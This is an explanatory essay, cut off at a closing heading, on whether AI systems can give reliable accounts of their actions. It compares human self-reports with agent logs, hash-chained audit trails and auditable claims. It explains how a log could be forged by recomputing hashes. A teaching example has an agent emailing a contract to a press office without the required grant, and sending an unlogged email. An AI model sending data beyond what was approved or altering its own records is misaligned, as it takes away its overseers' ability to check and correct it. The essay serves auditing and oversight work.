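# Whether AI systems can give consistent, standardised accounts of their actions

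## What an account is and who demands it

Accountability means answering to others for what one does. People and organisations do this by giving accounts. An account is what an actor, or someone answering for it, tells others about what the actor did and why. Examples include a company's report to its auditor, a minister's statement to parliament and a surgeon's testimony before a disciplinary tribunal. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or prepare many decisions that people used to make, and some carry out whole tasks with little supervision, so courts, regulators, auditors and customers also ask for accounts of what these systems do. Whether AI systems can give such accounts, and whether these would be more complete, truthful and uniform than the ones people give, depends on the kind of account and who asks for it. Lending illustrates how both matter.

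### A refused loan

Earnest Operations, an American company that makes and refinances private student loans, uses statistical models to decide on applications. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that closed an investigation of the company by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes in detail how the company refused applicants. It could refuse them at two early stages under fixed criteria, or "knockout rules". A later stage produced a risk score, which led to a recommendation to approve or refuse and, for an approval, an interest rate. Until 2018 the company's underwriters, the employees who assess loan applications, could in practice override the recommendation. These are the Attorney General's allegations. Earnest denies them and admitted nothing when it settled.

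If such a system refuses an applicant, US federal law requires the lender to send her a notice with specific reasons. The Attorney General can ask for much more, including policies, internal messages and the variables in each model. Inside the company, a compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that every new lending criterion met the fair-lending policy but, according to the Attorney General, never did. Each of them had some claim to a different account of the company's lending.

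Most writers on the subject use the model of accountability that Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and judge what it did, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. The forum is whoever has the standing to ask for an account, which could be a court, a regulator, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist.

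In the loan case, the actor is the lender. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) treats the model as only what the account is about. The lender's obligation comes from statute, though Bovens also counts informal obligations and ones that an actor takes on voluntarily. The lender explains itself through the notice to the applicant and the documents for the Attorney General. The questioning was an investigation, and the judgement was a list of alleged violations. As for consequences, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). It also took on duties to test its models every year and to keep data on each application.

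Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences, since reporting, justifying and debating might be enough. Bovens includes them because he thinks the possibility of consequences, whether or not any follow, distinguishes answering to a forum from volunteering information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because it leaves room for ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anybody but still get wrongs put right. On this definition the refused applicant is a rather weak forum, because she can ask questions and complain but can impose very little without a court or a regulator behind her.

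Publishing information does not by itself make an organisation accountable. A lender could publish its whole scoring formula and still answer to nobody. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024), a review of 67 articles, draws on earlier work to distinguish transparency, which lets onlookers see for themselves how a system works, from accountability, which requires an actor to come forward and explain to them how it works and why. People also use "accountable" more loosely to describe a company that behaves well. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, treats that sense as a virtue and separates it from accountability as a mechanism, which is the sense relevant here.

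In practice, an organisation answers to several forums at once, and they want different information and apply different criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of "many eyes". A dispute over the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple offered with the bank Goldman Sachs, is an example. In November 2019 a customer complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, and that a customer service agent could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination in data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. When the regulator asked about the individual complainants, the bank named the factors behind every decision, such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments. The law required the bank to explain refusals to customers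 but not the size of their credit limits, and the regulator faulted the bank for the confusion that resulted.

The reverse difficulty is "many hands", where a forum often cannot tell who in an organisation contributed what. At Earnest, people chose the weights and variables in an early scoring model, including a default rate that the US Department of Education calculates for each college. Underwriters adjusted the results, and other employees may have picked the reasons that went into the letter. An account from any one of them would explain only part of the refusal.

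### What happened, how it came about, and whether it was right

An account of a refusal can answer three questions: what happened, how the decision came about, and whether it was justified. The answer to the first might be that the system declined the application on a certain day, at the prescreening stage. The answer to the second might be that the applicant did not hold a green card and that, according to the Attorney General, Earnest had a knockout rule until June 2023 that declined everyone without at least that status.

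A lender could describe a refusal and its cause truthfully and completely without addressing whether the refusal was justified. The Attorney General alleged that the green card rule turned people away without considering their ability to repay, and that it created a risk of discrimination by national origin. If the lender told an applicant "we declined you because of your immigration status", the explanation would be true, but it would also give the applicant a reason to sue. Kroll draws the distinction in engineering terms, separating whether a system follows the rules people set for it from whether those are the right rules.

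A good justification for an action can be a false account of why someone did it. Philosophers of action separate normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, for which somebody actually does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she told parliament that the tax will reduce childhood obesity, she might be right, and the tax might be a good one, but her statement would be false as an account of why she introduced it. Philosophers also recognise reasons that explain an action without favouring it or motivating anybody. The factors in a scoring formula are presumably closer to these, since a formula has no motives.

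The timing of an account matters when it is meant to explain how a decision came about. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, points to American administrative law, where courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies afterwards. A late explanation may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

The explanation a person needs depends on what she wants to do with it, and common methods of explaining AI decisions don't always provide it. A counterfactual explanation, for example, tells a rejected loan applicant how much more income she would have needed for approval. This is useful if she accepts that she is a bad risk today and wants to become a better one. It is much less useful if she believes she would have repaid the loan, because she then needs evidence that the model made a mistake, and the counterfactual only shows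 her how to satisfy it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) bases its analysis on this difference and concludes that counterfactuals and several other popular methods have limited value for contesting a decision.

### Where accounts of an AI system come from

A credit-scoring model is a kind of formula that turns numbers about an applicant into a score. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works on text. It takes the text so far, in short pieces called tokens, and calculates how probable each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is finished. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, then train it further to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

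A language model usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. When somebody asks the model why it gave an answer, it produces the reply by the same token-by-token procedure. No separate part of the program reads the earlier calculation and reports it. The reply may still be accurate, but researchers have to test whether it is.

An agent is an AI system, now usually a language model with tools, that carries out a task in several steps. Ordinary software around the model gives it the task and a list of permitted operations, such as opening a file, searching a database or sending an email. The model writes a request for one of these operations. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until it writes a closing message. The software can log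 each request and result as it occurs.

That gives four sources of accounts, which people often run together:

| Source | What it might look like for a loan | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Record (log) | An entry with the time, the applicant's data, the score and the outcome | Ordinary software around the model; the developer who built the system or the deployer who uses it decides what to log |
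| Self-report | An agent checks an applicant's papers and ends with "All three payslips match the form" | The model |
| Calculated explanation | A ranking of factors with "debt relative to income" at the top, which a program works out by changing the inputs and comparing the scores | Separate software, which the deployer, the developer or an outside analyst runs |
| Stated reasons | An employee asks a language model why it advised refusal, and it writes "The applicant's income is irregular" | The model |

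The lender usually writes the applicant's letter, or has a program fill it in, from whatever sources it has, rather than sending any of these four in raw form. Besides these four, there is paperwork about the system as a whole. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish records from a system, which show how it actually ran, from records about it, such as test results, risk assessments and staff manuals. The developer often holds many of the records about the system. Earnest's settlement requires it to keep both kinds. For every application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used the prediction and the outcome. For every model, it must keep the training data, the parameters and the dates of use.

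### Five tests

People praise accounts in words that sound interchangeable and are not. The following five have fixed meanings from here on.

- A complete account leaves out no event within its stated scope.
- A faithful account names the factors that actually produced the decision, as opposed to factors that merely sound plausible.
- Accounts are consistent if they stay the same when someone puts the same case again, in other words or as a different person.
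- Accounts are standardised if they use the same fields, terms and rules across cases and systems, so that a reader can compare them.
- An intelligible account is one that its forum can understand and use.

Earnest's refusal letters show that a standardised account can be wrong. The Attorney General alleged that employees who declined an application by hand had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational variables that counted in the company's models, including the default rate at the applicant's college. An employee whose real reason was missing selected another, and the applicant received a readable letter in standard terms that gave the wrong reason. If the allegation is correct, the fixed menu caused the error.

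Automation did not solve the problem either. Earnest at one point used a model to generate the reasons for its letters, but the model sometimes failed to produce a specific one. The application then went to an employee, who had to determine why the scoring model had declined it without any insight into that model, and who could probably only guess.

A computer can check whether an account is in the right form, but passing that check doesn't show that the account is true. Brandes tested what such a check detects. He wrote three artificial decision records, made 164 copies with a single defect each, and ran them through a validator, a program that checks a document against a required format. The validator rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge were all blank. Brandes planted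 the defects himself, so the results don't show how often real records are defective. However common false entries are, a format check would accept them if they were correctly formatted.

A more complete account can be harder to understand. Kroll observes that nobody demands a full causal explanation of a human official's decision, and that one given in terms of neurons and their connections would be too complex to mean anything. Institutions accept selective explanations at a useful level of detail, which varies with the forum. The New York regulator went through several thousand pages of records and written responses on the Apple Card, while half a page could have been enough for a customer who wanted to know about her credit limit.

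## How well people account for their own decisions

Whether an AI system's accounts are good enough depends partly on how well people explain their own decisions, and people are worse at this than most of them think. Psychologists have tested people's explanations of everyday choices since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have compared doctors' notes and police reports with independent observation. Many of these studies examined situations where the researchers expected to find errors, so their error rates don't apply to human decisions in general.

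### Why people say they chose

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported a survey in which 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked about it directly. A larger survey of 378 people, using four different nightgowns, also showed a strong preference for the item on the right.

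The two psychologists concluded that people often explain a choice from general beliefs about what causes such choices, rather than by observing their own thinking. In another experiment, which supports this more directly, they gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students with the shorter version saw the description afterwards and predicted nearly the same effect. An outsider could therefore have guessed almost everything in the readers' explanations.

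People can even reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold and intolerant in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. In fact, their dislike of him had lowered their opinion of his accent.

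According to Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people explain their decisions accurately when the real cause is also a plausible one. An underwriter who turns down an applicant because of enormous debts will probably say so. A regulator most needs the truth when the applicant's accent tipped the decision, but the underwriter might well still sincerely cite the debts.

Nisbett and Wilson raised several objections to their own experiments. Position may have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who named a different one may have been right. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The psychologists had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique of the stocking study, argues that researchers have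 confused a decision process, which a person might observe by introspection, with the causes of that process, which she might not. This distinction matters for the theory of introspection but is less helpful to a court that suspects discrimination, because the court wants to know what caused the decision, whether or not anybody could have observed the cause by introspection.

Another weakness of the stocking survey as evidence is that the effect of position appears only in the group as a whole, so nobody can tell which of the 52 people gave a false explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant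 had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of the 354 switched trials. The total was still no more than 26% after the researchers questioned them, told them about the switches and let them pick out suspicious photographs. Of the people who had missed every switch, 84% believed they would have noticed one.

Some of the explanations were certainly false, because they referred to features that only the wrong face had. Others described the face the participant had really chosen. Independent raters found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between explanations of real and switched choices. Confidence and detail would therefore not have helped a manager or judge identify the false explanations.

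The choices were trivial, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have caught the switches if they had been looking for them. But the effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), which used jam and tea, participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

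Careful questioning seems to help a great deal. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment with photographs, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided participants in describing how they had chosen. With this help, they detected 80% of the switches. This suggests that people have more access to their decisions than their first answers indicate. Few employees get such an interview after a routine decision, though. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues argue from evidence of people's unaided performance that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard.

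### What professionals write down

A professional's written record ought to be more reliable than a shopper's explanation. Doctors and police officers know others may rely on what they write, they usually write it soon after the event, and they mostly record what they did rather than why.

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, checked the notes of nine trainee emergency doctors against 180 of their meetings with patients. Observers followed the doctors, recorded the conversations and ticked off each step of the physical examination on a checklist. The doctors had agreed to observation but did not know that the study concerned the accuracy of their notes. The researchers then counted the body systems, such as the heart or the skin, that the doctor reported covering in each note.

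The doctors said they had examined 1,429 body systems in cases where an observer could have seen the examination, and the observers confirmed 760 of these (53.2%). For questions about symptoms, the recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the systems in the notes. More than half of the notes included a stock sentence stating that all other systems were negative, which the researchers took to mean that the doctor had asked about all 14. Without that sentence, the confirmed share rises to 54.2%.

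The doctors' records were much more accurate for examinations relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, only three of 55 recorded examinations of that region lacked confirmation, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose or throat. Berdahl and colleagues point to software that fills in standard text automatically, and to payment rules that have tied American doctors' pay to their documentation since 1995, but they did not test either explanation. If they are right, the documentation system caused some of the errors, much as Earnest's drop-down menu allegedly did in its refusal letters.

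The sample was small, with nine trainees from a single programme, and some unconfirmed examinations could have taken place without the observer noticing. But when two observers independently watched the same examination, their checklists agreed 96.8% of the time, so observer error can hardly explain a gap this large.

Police officers often have to write about events that were fast, violent and confusing. In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues staged a domestic dispute in which 11 experienced officers had to subdue a training dummy. After two more calls, meant to distract them, each officer wrote a report on the dispute from memory. The officers then watched their own camera footage and corrected their reports.

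On average, each officer corrected 5.4 errors that the researchers classed as moderate, such as miscounting the uses of force or putting them in the wrong order. The officers also corrected an average of 0.9 major errors, such as leaving out a use of force. Even after seeing the footage, eight of the 11 never mentioned a third person who was in the room. Two of them left out nine uses of force between them, all clearly visible on their own recordings. Nine officers still rated themselves very confident in the details of their revised reports.

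TASER, which makes body cameras, paid for the study, and most of its authors worked for the company, advised it or owned its shares. This is a good reason to be wary of the conclusion that cameras improve reports, but there is less reason to doubt the omissions, especially those that remained after officers watched the video.

A court or regulator can at least question a report that contains a mistake, but it may never learn of an event that nobody reports. After a federal court found the stop-and-frisk practices of the New York City Police Department (NYPD) unconstitutional, it appointed a monitor and ordered officers to report every stop they make on suspicion. For the NYPD Monitor's *NYPD Underreporting of Terry Stops Report* (2024), the monitor's team identified stops in a sample of body-camera videos and looked for the matching reports. According to amNewYork's *NYPD 'chronically' underreported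 encounters with civilians, civil rights groups say*, officers had documented 69% of the stops from 2022 and a smaller share of those from 2023.

Honest disagreement about what counts as a stop could explain some of the gap, but not all of it. ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a separate study of camera footage, found no report for 23% of the people in encounters that the officers themselves had classified as stops.

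Missing reports also distort the statistics that regulators compile from the remaining ones. Peter Zimroth, an earlier monitor, warned that undocumented stops could undermine the analyses meant to detect racial disparities (Amsterdam News, 2021). The police department replied that underreporting happens "because human beings make mistakes". That may be true, but random mistakes would distort the statistics less than a habit of leaving out the stops that are hardest to justify, and regulators cannot tell from the reports alone which happened.

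### The same case in different hands

Even when every file contains sensible reasons, the outcome may depend on which employee handled the case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this unwanted variation "noise", in their book of that title. Their best-known example comes from a large insurance company, where underwriters set customers' premiums. Executives there wrote detailed descriptions of realistic cases, and underwriters priced the same cases independently, without knowing that the exercise was about disagreement.

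The researchers took each pair of underwriters who had priced the same case and divided the difference between their two premiums by the average of the two. For example, premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, so the difference is 55%. The median difference across all pairs was also 55%, so half of the pairs disagreed by more. The executives had expected about 10%. Claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost the company, did the same exercise and had a median difference of 43%.

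These figures come from one unnamed company, where underwriters each priced written cases alone. In practice, some would have consulted a colleague or negotiated with a broker, which might have narrowed or widened the differences in price. The exercise also measured decisions, not explanations. Still, each underwriter could presumably have given a respectable justification for the price, and an auditor reading one file at a time would have seen nothing wrong. The disagreement was visible only because several people priced the same case, which an insurer normally has no reason to pay for.

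A single person can also be inconsistent. The same book cites an experiment in which software developers estimated, on two separate days, how long the same task would take. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average. A developer who had to justify both estimates would need two incompatible explanations.

### Expecting to answer for a decision

People might take more care over a decision if they know they will have to justify it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that the effect depends heavily on whom people must answer to and when they learn that they will have to.

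People who have to explain a decision tend to move towards their audience's view if they know it, because that is the easiest way to produce an acceptable answer. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments in their own defence. Accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and when they don't know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and wants to know how the person reached the decision rather than just how it turned out.

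An earlier experiment by Tetlock shows why the timing matters. Participants read the evidence in a murder case, and most of them gave too much weight to whatever came first. Those told before reading that they would have to justify their verdict did not make this mistake. Those told only after reading still made it, presumably because they had already taken in the evidence carelessly and could not undo that.

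Accountability can even make a judgement worse, since caution helps only when the task needs careful thought. Irrelevant details about a person tend to weaken the influence of the relevant ones. The review describes experiments in which this error grew when people expected to justify themselves, apparently because they tried to use all the information they had, useful or not.

These were mostly short laboratory tasks, so meeting the same conditions in an office won't necessarily produce the same results. But many real forums don't seem to meet them. A bank's compliance staff usually know what the regulator wants to hear, and an employee often learns that a decision is under investigation only months after making it. In such cases, the research gives more reason to expect a defensible explanation than a better decision.

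### What people do well

People can answer questions that nobody foresaw. An underwriter gives her reason for a refusal on a form, but an investigator can also ask her whether a colleague put pressure on her, what she thought an ambiguous payslip meant, or which missing document would have changed her mind. Her answers may be wrong, for all the reasons the experiments reveal, but the investigator can ask follow-up questions and compare her answers with her emails and her colleagues' memories.

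People can also correct themselves. In cross-examination, a witness shown a document or video that contradicts her can withdraw, qualify or defend what she said. Dawes's officers similarly revised their reports, though incompletely. The order matters here too, because footage can replace a memory as well as refresh it. In Police1's *Researchers allow officers to watch BWC footage after writing an initial report*, researchers who ran a field experiment on this recommend that officers keep the first version and mark every later change. A court can then see both what the officer remembered and what the video added. The researchers also warn that the video is not automatically right when it conflicts with the officer's memory.

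Institutions partly make up for people's limits in accounting for their own decisions. Minutes record a meeting's decisions before anyone has a motive to remember them differently. A judge who must publish a written judgment commits to reasons that an appeal court can examine. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) discusses the philosopher Maclure's view that such norms and checks may neutralise the cognitive limits of individuals. Peters adds that people who have given a reason often go on to act in line with it.

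Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. In the emergency department study, a trainee doctor and a supervisor had both signed every note, yet observers could not confirm almost half of the examinations. A second signature adds little if the signer did not watch the work. The cameras in New York were more useful because they recorded stops whether or not the officer later filled in a form, so the monitor could count the missing forms. Cameras only help if they are running, so the NYPD Monitor's *Monitor's Thirty-Second Report* (2026) tracks whether officers record their stops on video as well as whether they report them.

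## Complete records of what an AI system did, and how an auditor tests them

The software around an AI agent can log each action as it happens, so its records could be much more complete than the ones people write about their own work. Their completeness depends on what the deployer chose to log and whether every action passed through the logging software. An auditor who arrives months later has to find out both.

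### What a log can contain

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describe a firm whose agent reads a case folder, summarises it and emails documents to people outside the firm. They invented the firm and its records for teaching, and did not run an agent. When such an agent emails a contract, software can record at least seven things about the action.

| Entry | What a reader can establish from it | What it leaves open |
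|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which model, settings and tools the firm was using, and whether they match the ones it had tested | Whether that version was good enough for the job |
| Instructions | What the firm and the user told the agent to do, including any limits | Whether the model followed them |
| Input | Which documents and messages the model received | Which parts of them affected its output |
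| Tool call with its arguments | That the model requested an email to this address with this attachment | Whether the email went out |
| Result | What the mail software replied, such as "accepted" or an error message | Whether the reply was accurate |
| Approval | That someone using a particular account pressed "approve" | What that person had read and understood |
| Time | The order of events, such as whether the approval came before the email | Whether one event caused another |

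The arguments of a tool call are the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and attachment of an email. A log without them might show that the agent sent 40 emails in March, but a client could not use it to find out whether her contract went to a newspaper. Even so, Zhao and colleagues found that one draft standard's minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

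*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), a set of reusable designs for agent software, recommends linking each action to the request that triggered it and recording errors as well as successes. In Yu's design, the software writes one entry before an action starts and another when it finishes or fails. If the program crashes partway through, the first entry still shows that the action began.

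The entries in a log don't show why the model chose an action. A log can hold all the text that went into the model and all the text that came out, including any reasoning the model wrote before acting. It doesn't show the calculation in between, in which the model made the choice. But an investigator can use the log to run an experiment. With the same model version, instructions and input, she can run the case again, change one detail and see whether the action changes. She can't test a human underwriter this way, because the underwriter will remember the first case.

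Like the second signature on the emergency doctors' notes, an approval entry doesn't show what the person had looked at before approving. The times of the entries sometimes help. For example, they can show that someone approved a 40-page contract two seconds after it appeared on her screen, too soon to have read it.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

An auditor who receives a log needs to know whether anyone has edited it since the software wrote it. A common safeguard is a hash chain, which is built with a hash function. A hash function, written H, turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing even one character produces a very different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash.

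In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on the entry itself and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. A log with three entries might look like this:

- e₁ = "10:00, agent opens case folder", with h₁ = H(h₀, e₁)
- e₂ = "10:02, agent emails contract to a journalist", with h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)
- e₃ = "10:05, agent emails summary to the client", with h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

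Suppose an employee later changes "a journalist" in the second entry to "the firm's lawyer", producing a new version, e₂′. Anyone who recalculates the second hash gets H(h₁, e₂′), which differs from the stored h₂, so the change is obvious.

A more careful employee would also replace the stored hashes. She would calculate h₂′ = H(h₁, e₂′) and then h₃′ = H(h₂′, e₃), and put both in the log. Every hash would then match its entry, so an auditor who had only the log could not detect the change. The forgery fails only if someone outside the firm, such as the auditor, received h₃ before the change. Because h₃ depends on h₂, which depends on the original e₂, the forged h₃′ would not match the auditor's copy. Deleting the second entry would also cause a mismatch.

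A hash that another party holds in this way is a checkpoint, and it protects only the entries up to that point. If the auditor had received only h₁, the employee could rewrite the second and third entries undetected.

Now suppose that nobody alters the log, but the agent sent another email at 10:03 that no software recorded. The log has the same three entries and hashes, and h₃ matches the auditor's copy. The log has integrity because every entry is still as the software wrote it, but it is incomplete because it omits an event within its scope. A hash chain protects integrity but cannot reveal an event that was never recorded. It also cannot detect an entry that was false when written, because the software calculates a valid hash whether or not the entry is true.

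The distinction matters in practice because of who writes the logs. *Hearsay* (2026) is a benchmark for records written by agent harnesses, the software around an agent. In all sixteen agent frameworks that the researchers audited, only the harness wrote the record. The researchers also had five harnesses run fourteen tasks, then asked AI models from three companies and a panel of people to answer questions about the runs using the records. Readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten. But when the researchers altered the records, the best reader noticed only half of the alterations, and the two readers that named the fault most often could not tell what a harness had left out. So an accurate log can be a very good guide to a failure, but still give its reader little means of checking its accuracy.

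An auditor can check a record by comparing it with a second one from a different writer. *Hearsay* compares the harness's record, in both directions, with a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Events that appear only in the ledger are omissions from the harness's record, and those that appear only in the harness's record are probably inventions. Zhao and colleagues report that a hash chain over the harness's log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications planted by the researchers, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test was small and didn't measure how often real harnesses leave things out, but the hash chain's failure follows from how it works, because the harness had hashed its own faulty record.

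Accountants have long made the same comparison by tracing invoices to entries in a company's books and entries back to invoices. The New York police monitor checked in only one direction, starting from camera footage and looking for the matching stop reports.

### Joining technical records to approvals

A log of an agent's actions does not show who chose the model, who tested it, or who decided to let customers use it, and an organisation may have to answer for these decisions too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping them in the same record as the technical events. It defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident set of records from which a reader can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it.

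Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later tell him the mortgage it recommended is unsuitable for his income. The bank wants to know which version of the model he was talking to, what standing instructions it had, who had approved it for customers and whether anyone had made an emergency change. The researchers write that in many organisations this information is scattered across engineers' tools, configuration files and email threads.

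In this design, small pieces of software inside the bank's existing systems send an entry to a common log after each relevant event, such as the end of a training run, a test result, a release to customers or a change of settings. People add three types of entry. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset. A waiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that somebody vouches for, for example that the tests are finished. Each of these contains the name of the person who made the decision, the reason, any conditions, and references to documents such as a risk assessment. Every entry in the log also has a time, a type and the identifiers of the model, dataset and deployment it concerns, so an investigator can retrieve everything about one chatbot in chronological order.

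This format lets the bank automatically apply simple rules, such as requiring an approval before every release. A comparable rule at Earnest would have revealed the lending criteria that the Attorney General said lacked the required certification.

Several companies often build one system together, and they may not want to show each other their logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish a signed reference to its own log entries, along with a few non-sensitive details such as version numbers and hashes. An auditor could then trace a model from its developer to the bank without reading either company's secrets, which would help with the problem of many hands.

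The log is a hash chain, with the word "GENESIS" as h₀. Ojewale and colleagues say an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened it. This claim is too strong for a chain without an outside checkpoint, because someone could delete the last ten entries and the shorter chain would still pass this check. Their proposal allows for registering hashes with an external service, which would solve the problem, but their small demonstration program stores its chain in an ordinary file.

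They don't claim that the trail establishes causes. It shows that the bank changed the chatbot's instructions on Monday and that the customer received bad advice on Tuesday, but not whether the change caused the advice. To find that out, the bank would still have to study the conversation and interview its staff. They also leave to future research whether auditors and regulators would use such trails, and whether keeping one changes how people behave.

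### Turning a statement into a claim that an auditor can test

Even an excellent log won't help an auditor who does not know what she is checking. Companies say things like "our agent is safe" or "every action is logged", and no particular record could settle the former. Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when someone has specified four things before anyone looks at the records:

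- the policy that the agent is supposed to follow, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that the auditor needs and can obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

This is adapted from professional assurance work, in which an accountant first asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether she can get the evidence. The list includes the records' writers because an auditor can trust a record only as far as she can trust whoever wrote it or could have changed it.

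An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if all the recorded actions within its scope complied and there is evidence that no such action is missing from the records. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to say which record was missing.

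The invented firm says that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can audit that claim as worded, because it does not specify a period or a record, or define "approves". Zhao and colleagues rewrite it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, a formal permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must specify the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent.

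The new claim is narrower than the old one. It excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval for a batch of documents going to the same recipient. A customer who relied on the original claim might feel a little cheated, but at least she can see what the firm is promising.

Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs each grant, and the mail gateway logs each delivery and calculates the hash of each attachment. Every external email has to pass through the gateway.

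### One claim, five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues then vary what the auditor receives. In State A she has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent may email any address, although its task involves just one outside lawyer, and that the firm has set up an approval step. These facts are useful for judging what the agent could do, but they don't show what it did in March, so the claim is undecidable.

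In State B she has all three logs and looks at one email, tx-19. According to the agent's log, the email went out under grant g-5531. The authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user called Alvarez approved that grant for the same recipient and the same attachment hash. Four seconds later the gateway recorded delivery to that recipient, with a matching hash. This email complied with P-7, and the auditor does not have to rely on the agent's own account to establish that. She still cannot support the claim about March until she has matched every other delivery in the same way.

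State C is the email that contradicts the claim. On 6 March the agent sent tx-23, with an attachment, to an address at a press office, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat window but no grant. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it has none that covers this email.

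Alvarez may well have wanted to send that email. The chat window recorded a click under her account, and in everyday language she approved it, so the firm's original sentence might be true here. P-7 requires more than the click because the click is an entry in the agent's own log, while the grant comes from a system the agent does not control. The verdict covers only whether the email met the policy, not what Alvarez intended or who is legally responsible.

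State D concerns tx-31. The agent's log contains no grant for it and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. The grant may still have existed, so the auditor cannot report a violation. She marks the verdict on this email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failing. This is fair to an honest firm, but a dishonest one could gain by losing an incriminating log. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when records are missing, and whether a missing record should ever count as a violation.

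In State E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and everything verifies. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists a fourth that the auditor would not otherwise have known about. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same email account. The server has no grant for the email, so if the agent sent it, the agent broke the policy. The verdict on that email is also undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

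### Why a clean log cannot support a claim by itself

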